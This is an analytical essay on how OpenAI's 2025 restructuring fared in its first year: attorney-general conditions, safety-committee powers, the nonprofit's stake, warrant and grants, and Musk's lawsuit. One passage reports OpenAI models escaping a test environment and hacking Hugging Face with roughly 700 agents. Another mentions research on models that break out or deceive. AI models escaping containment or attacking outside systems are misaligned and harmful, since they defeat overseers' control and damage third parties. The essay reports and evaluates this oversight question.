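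Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, calling the control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. The board's firing of Altman in November 2023 is evidence against Weissman's view, but Altman's quick return is stronger evidence for it.

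Bonta said his office would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI's charitable mission and on safety, and Jennings promised to hold the company to its responsibilities. Under the MOU, senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, a duty Mowshowitz's paraphrase omits. The MOU also lets a San Francisco court settle disputes. Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring throughout, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan.

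### The first year of compliance

OpenAI met the deadline for a second separate director about seven weeks early, on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the nonprofit's board alone. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, accepts that this satisfied the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. One could quibble that the MOU refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which might mean someone already serving in October 2025, but Delaware's summary doesn't use that word, and even *OpenAI Report Card* doesn't press the point.

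The SSC has used its powers at least twice. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two model delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). His testimony is the best public evidence against Weissman's charge, but the quoted parts don't include dates for the two formal requests. The SSC had held its powers since September 2024, so those requests may predate the recapitalization.

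A much harder challenge came that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, which involved around 700 AI agents, on 21 July 2026. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

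These were plainly decisions about safety and security, so the mission-only rule applied to them on any reading of the MOU. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. The incident also exposed a limit in the power Mowshowitz had praised. The SSC oversees both development and deployment, but its explicit power to halt applies to releases, and these models caused the damage before their release. OpenAI has since said that the SSC will oversee its investigation.

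Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to supervise the company, so the work falls to part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that makes a committee of the nonprofit the final check on safety.

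In September 2026, the campaign reviewed the conditions and rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, resources for the nonprofit, and the independence of the PBC's board. It rated the power to appoint directors and the SSC's power to halt releases as intact. For many of the others, it could only presume compliance, because neither the record of meetings with the attorneys general nor the contract that sets out the SSC's approval rights is public.

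California Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and then subpoenaed OpenAI. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had followed with its own investigative subpoena.

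Mowshowitz's doubt about Delaware looks weaker now that Jennings has subpoenaed OpenAI, within about a year of approving the deal. But a subpoena only starts an investigation, and he was responding to a warning about what she would do if OpenAI broke its commitments. If she finds that it broke them and takes it to court, he will have been wrong.

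## What happened to the nonprofit's stake and money afterwards

### The remaining equity

Mowshowitz doubted that the nonprofit would keep even the 26% it received in October 2025, writing that "we will be lucky" if it "meaningfully retains the remainder of its equity." He argued that when a charity holds more profit or control than the people around it want it to have, they keep trying to take it away and eventually succeed.

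Thirteen months later, the stake was worth more than when Mowshowitz wrote. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2025, which the New York Times obtained, shows $140.2 billion in equity at the end of that year and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to Slashdot. The total of $167 billion made the nonprofit the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Estimates from 2026 are higher, at $180 billion in the article *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* and close to $200 billion from Not For Private Gain in September.

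The nonprofit's percentage has almost certainly fallen, however. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page and so a weak source, lists a funding round early in 2026 in which OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The new investors would own 14.3% of the company, and the nonprofit's 26% would shrink by that proportion to about 22.3%. That stake would be worth about $190 billion, between the two other estimates, so the page is probably about right. Any new shares for employees would have lowered the percentage a little more.

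This drop in the nonprofit's percentage is dilution, which isn't what Mowshowitz was worried about. When a company sells new shares, every existing owner's percentage falls in the same proportion, but the company gains the buyers' cash. On these figures, the nonprofit's stake was worth about $190 billion both just before the round (26% of $730 billion) and just after it (22.3% of $852 billion). The nonprofit lost money in the round only if OpenAI sold the shares for less than they were worth.

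His forecast would come true if the nonprofit's shares were transferred to someone else for less than they were worth. Not For Private Gain, which was looking for broken promises, reported no such transfer in September 2026 but described how one could happen. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake, and it has not made clear whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, possibly the nonprofit's. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all shareholders would split the cost, and the nonprofit's part would be between $9 billion and $10 billion. If the shares came from the nonprofit, it would lose more than a fifth of its stake, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing.

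Selling shares to pay for grants would also shrink the nonprofit's stake, but the stake is meant to fund grants, so such a sale shouldn't count as evidence for Mowshowitz's claims.

If OpenAI goes public, better evidence will come from its S-1, the registration document for a US stock-market listing, because the public version normally names the largest shareholders. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that the company had submitted an S-1 confidentially but had not decided when to list. Mowshowitz had calculated that a listing at $1 trillion could make the nonprofit's stake worth up to $260 billion, depending on how many new shares OpenAI sold. After the 2026 round, the equivalent figure is about $223 billion, before any dilution from shares sold in the listing.

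So far the nonprofit has kept its shares, and there is no sign of the second expropriation Mowshowitz expected. He gave no date for his forecast, so it could still come true.

### The warrant

Mowshowitz wrote that he had "no expectation that these warrants would get honored," because the nonprofit had already lost its previous rights. OpenAI has published the tenfold condition but not the number of shares the nonprofit would then receive.

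EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) describes the $26.8 billion in the tax filing only as rights to shares, but a Chinese report on the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), refers to warrants. The rights are probably warrants, since it is hard to see what else they could be.

The figure may be an estimate of what the warrant itself was worth at the end of 2025, allowing for the chance that it never pays out. In that case, readers can't infer the number of shares from it, because the warrant's value also depends on how likely it is to pay out. Or the figure may be the current price of the shares the warrant covers. Those shares would then come to 19% of the nonprofit's existing holding, or almost exactly 5% of the company. That round number suggests the second reading, but it could be a coincidence.

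On either reading, the warrant makes up for only part of what the nonprofit gave up. Even the full $26.8 billion is little more than a quarter of the $98 billion loss estimated earlier for a $500 billion company using Levine's caps. If the warrant is for 5% of the company, it would bring in about $250 billion at a $5 trillion valuation, where the estimated loss is $3.4 trillion. The number of shares is supposed to rise with the price beyond that point, so the warrant could do better at the highest valuations.

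The trigger is $5 trillion only if OpenAI never issues another share. The condition depends on the share price, so each new share raises the company value needed to meet it. If the 2026 round was as *Leaked Cap Table* describes it, the number of shares grew by about 17% and the trigger is now around $5.8 trillion. The share price had also risen by 46%, so it must still rise nearly sevenfold, or about 14% a year, by October 2040. That is still a demanding target, and EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months at about $50 billion.

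Mowshowitz could be proved right about the warrant well before 2040, for instance if OpenAI canceled it or persuaded the nonprofit to give it up cheaply before a stock-market listing, but he cannot be proved wrong until then. The share price may well never rise tenfold, in which case the warrant would pay nothing under its terms and his forecast would never be tested.

### Where the money has gone

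When the deal closed, Taylor announced that the nonprofit would start by committing $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience." Altman described resilience so broadly, from technical safety to economic impact, that Mowshowitz thought the money could go to almost anything. He assumed by default that the money would improve the near-term world but "do little to guard against the dangers or downsides of AGI," and that the nonprofit would "largely be a de facto customer of OpenAI," much as Lovely had predicted in May.

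The first grants fit the part of Mowshowitz's claim about ordinary good works. In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million on the advice of a commission that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta (Fortune, 2026). That December the nonprofit gave $40.5 million of it to 208 community organizations. The grants supported work including technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofit's tax filing shows about $41 million in grants for all of 2025, so these grants were nearly all of its giving that year.

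The same grants are poor evidence that the nonprofit is a customer of OpenAI. Associated Press (2025) reported that recipients could use the money however they liked. Mowshowitz had written that the $50 million program "looked a lot like exactly this" and that he didn't think the money had been well spent. He wrote this a month before the nonprofit announced any recipients, so he can only have been judging the program's design.

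A second wave of $9.5 million comes closer to what he described, because it went to organizations that use AI in their work. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists OCHIN as a recipient. OCHIN helps rural and community health-care providers adopt digital tools at more than 2,200 sites, and some of these providers may well buy from OpenAI. But even if all of a $1 billion annual grant budget came back to OpenAI, it would add only about 2% to annualized revenue of $50 billion.

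The nonprofit can also benefit the company by paying for things the company would otherwise have paid for. In June 2026 the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their ordinary corporate funds. If the company would have joined anyway, the nonprofit saved it money and got nothing extra for its own mission. This is a better example of Mowshowitz's concern than any of the community grants, although nobody outside OpenAI can know what the company would have done.

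Grantmaking grew quickly in 2026. In March the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. The amounts it announced for its main early programs were these:

| Program | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first $50 million | $50 million | Community groups, including health care and local journalism |
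| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | Community groups |
| Life sciences and curing diseases | $100 million in first grants | Preventing and treating diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million in first grants | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |

The resilience program is the main evidence against Mowshowitz. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved from the company's side to run it. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that AI models could "break out," deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design, and he lists human control over models as one of the program's four areas. OpenAI says the money will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing safety failures. Such failures are dangers of AGI on any definition, and so are engineered pandemics, which the program also covers.

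Zaremba does not say how much goes to each area. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the $1 billion. That is more than twice what the nonprofit had in total at the start of 2025, but Mowshowitz could fairly call it small compared with a $190 billion stake. The nonprofit's announcements also suggest other priorities. Of the ten latest that the OpenAI Foundation listed in November 2026, seven were about programs for cities, community groups, farmers, health data and the like, and three were about hiring and board appointments. Announcements are a crude measure, since a single safety grant could be larger than several community programs.

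Whether medical research counts as a diversion depends on how one reads the mission. Mowshowitz called curing diseases a worthy cause but "highly off mission." Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical of OpenAI, describes it as aligned with the mission. Using AI to cure Alzheimer's would plainly serve the mission, so Mowshowitz's complaint makes more sense as one about priorities. Many other funders pay for medical research, and few pay for work on controlling AI.

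He was also concerned about how quickly the nonprofit would spend the money. He thought $25 billion could "move needles" if spent soon, but would matter much less as an endowment spent slowly. Zaremba promises the money only "in the years ahead." At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years or longer, because the $1 billion also pays for programs outside the pledge. Not For Private Gain contrasted this pace with a recent interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

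The $1 billion is about half a percent of the stake. A private foundation would have to pay out around 5% a year, which here would be more than $9 billion. That rule does not apply because the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains. The nonprofit also has a practical excuse for giving less, since most of its wealth is on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out, and it made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Going from $41 million in grants to $1 billion in commitments within a year is fast for any charity. It is slow only if one believes OpenAI's leaders about how soon AGI will arrive, as the people who set up the nonprofit do.

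Mowshowitz was therefore mostly right about the first year's grants, which went to generic good works. There is little evidence for his claim that the nonprofit would mainly be OpenAI's customer. The resilience, life-science and 2026 community grants in the table add up to only $280 million of the $1 billion, so whether the money addresses the dangers of AGI depends largely on the rest.

### Musk's lawsuit

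Mowshowitz expected the deal to go ahead ("Probably this is happening") and named Musk's lawsuit as the last major obstacle. He thought the suit's weak point was standing, meaning whether Musk was entitled to sue over the charity's assets, and said the judge had made clear that the case otherwise had merit.

Musk's suit against OpenAI failed in May 2026. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the amount at stake at $150 billion. Mowshowitz was right about the outcome, but the suit failed because it was filed too late, not because Musk lacked standing. His forecast was also fairly safe, because the deal had closed three days earlier and both attorneys general had agreed not to object.

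The verdict rested on a time limit, which can defeat a strong claim as well as a weak one, so it isn't evidence that the nonprofit got a fair price. Musk also sued in 2024, more than a year before the price was settled, and his main complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. OpenAI won, but the court did not approve the nonprofit's 26% stake. The judge's earlier remarks about merit were not a finding in favor of OpenAI's critics either.

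A court could still review the price if Musk won an appeal or an attorney general reopened the matter. Mowshowitz had noted that the official approvals were provisional and that others might sue. But the exchange has become harder to undo since he wrote, because investors have put in a great deal of new money on the understanding that they were buying ordinary, uncapped shares. If a court decided the price was too low, it would probably find it easier to award the nonprofit more shares than to restore the caps.
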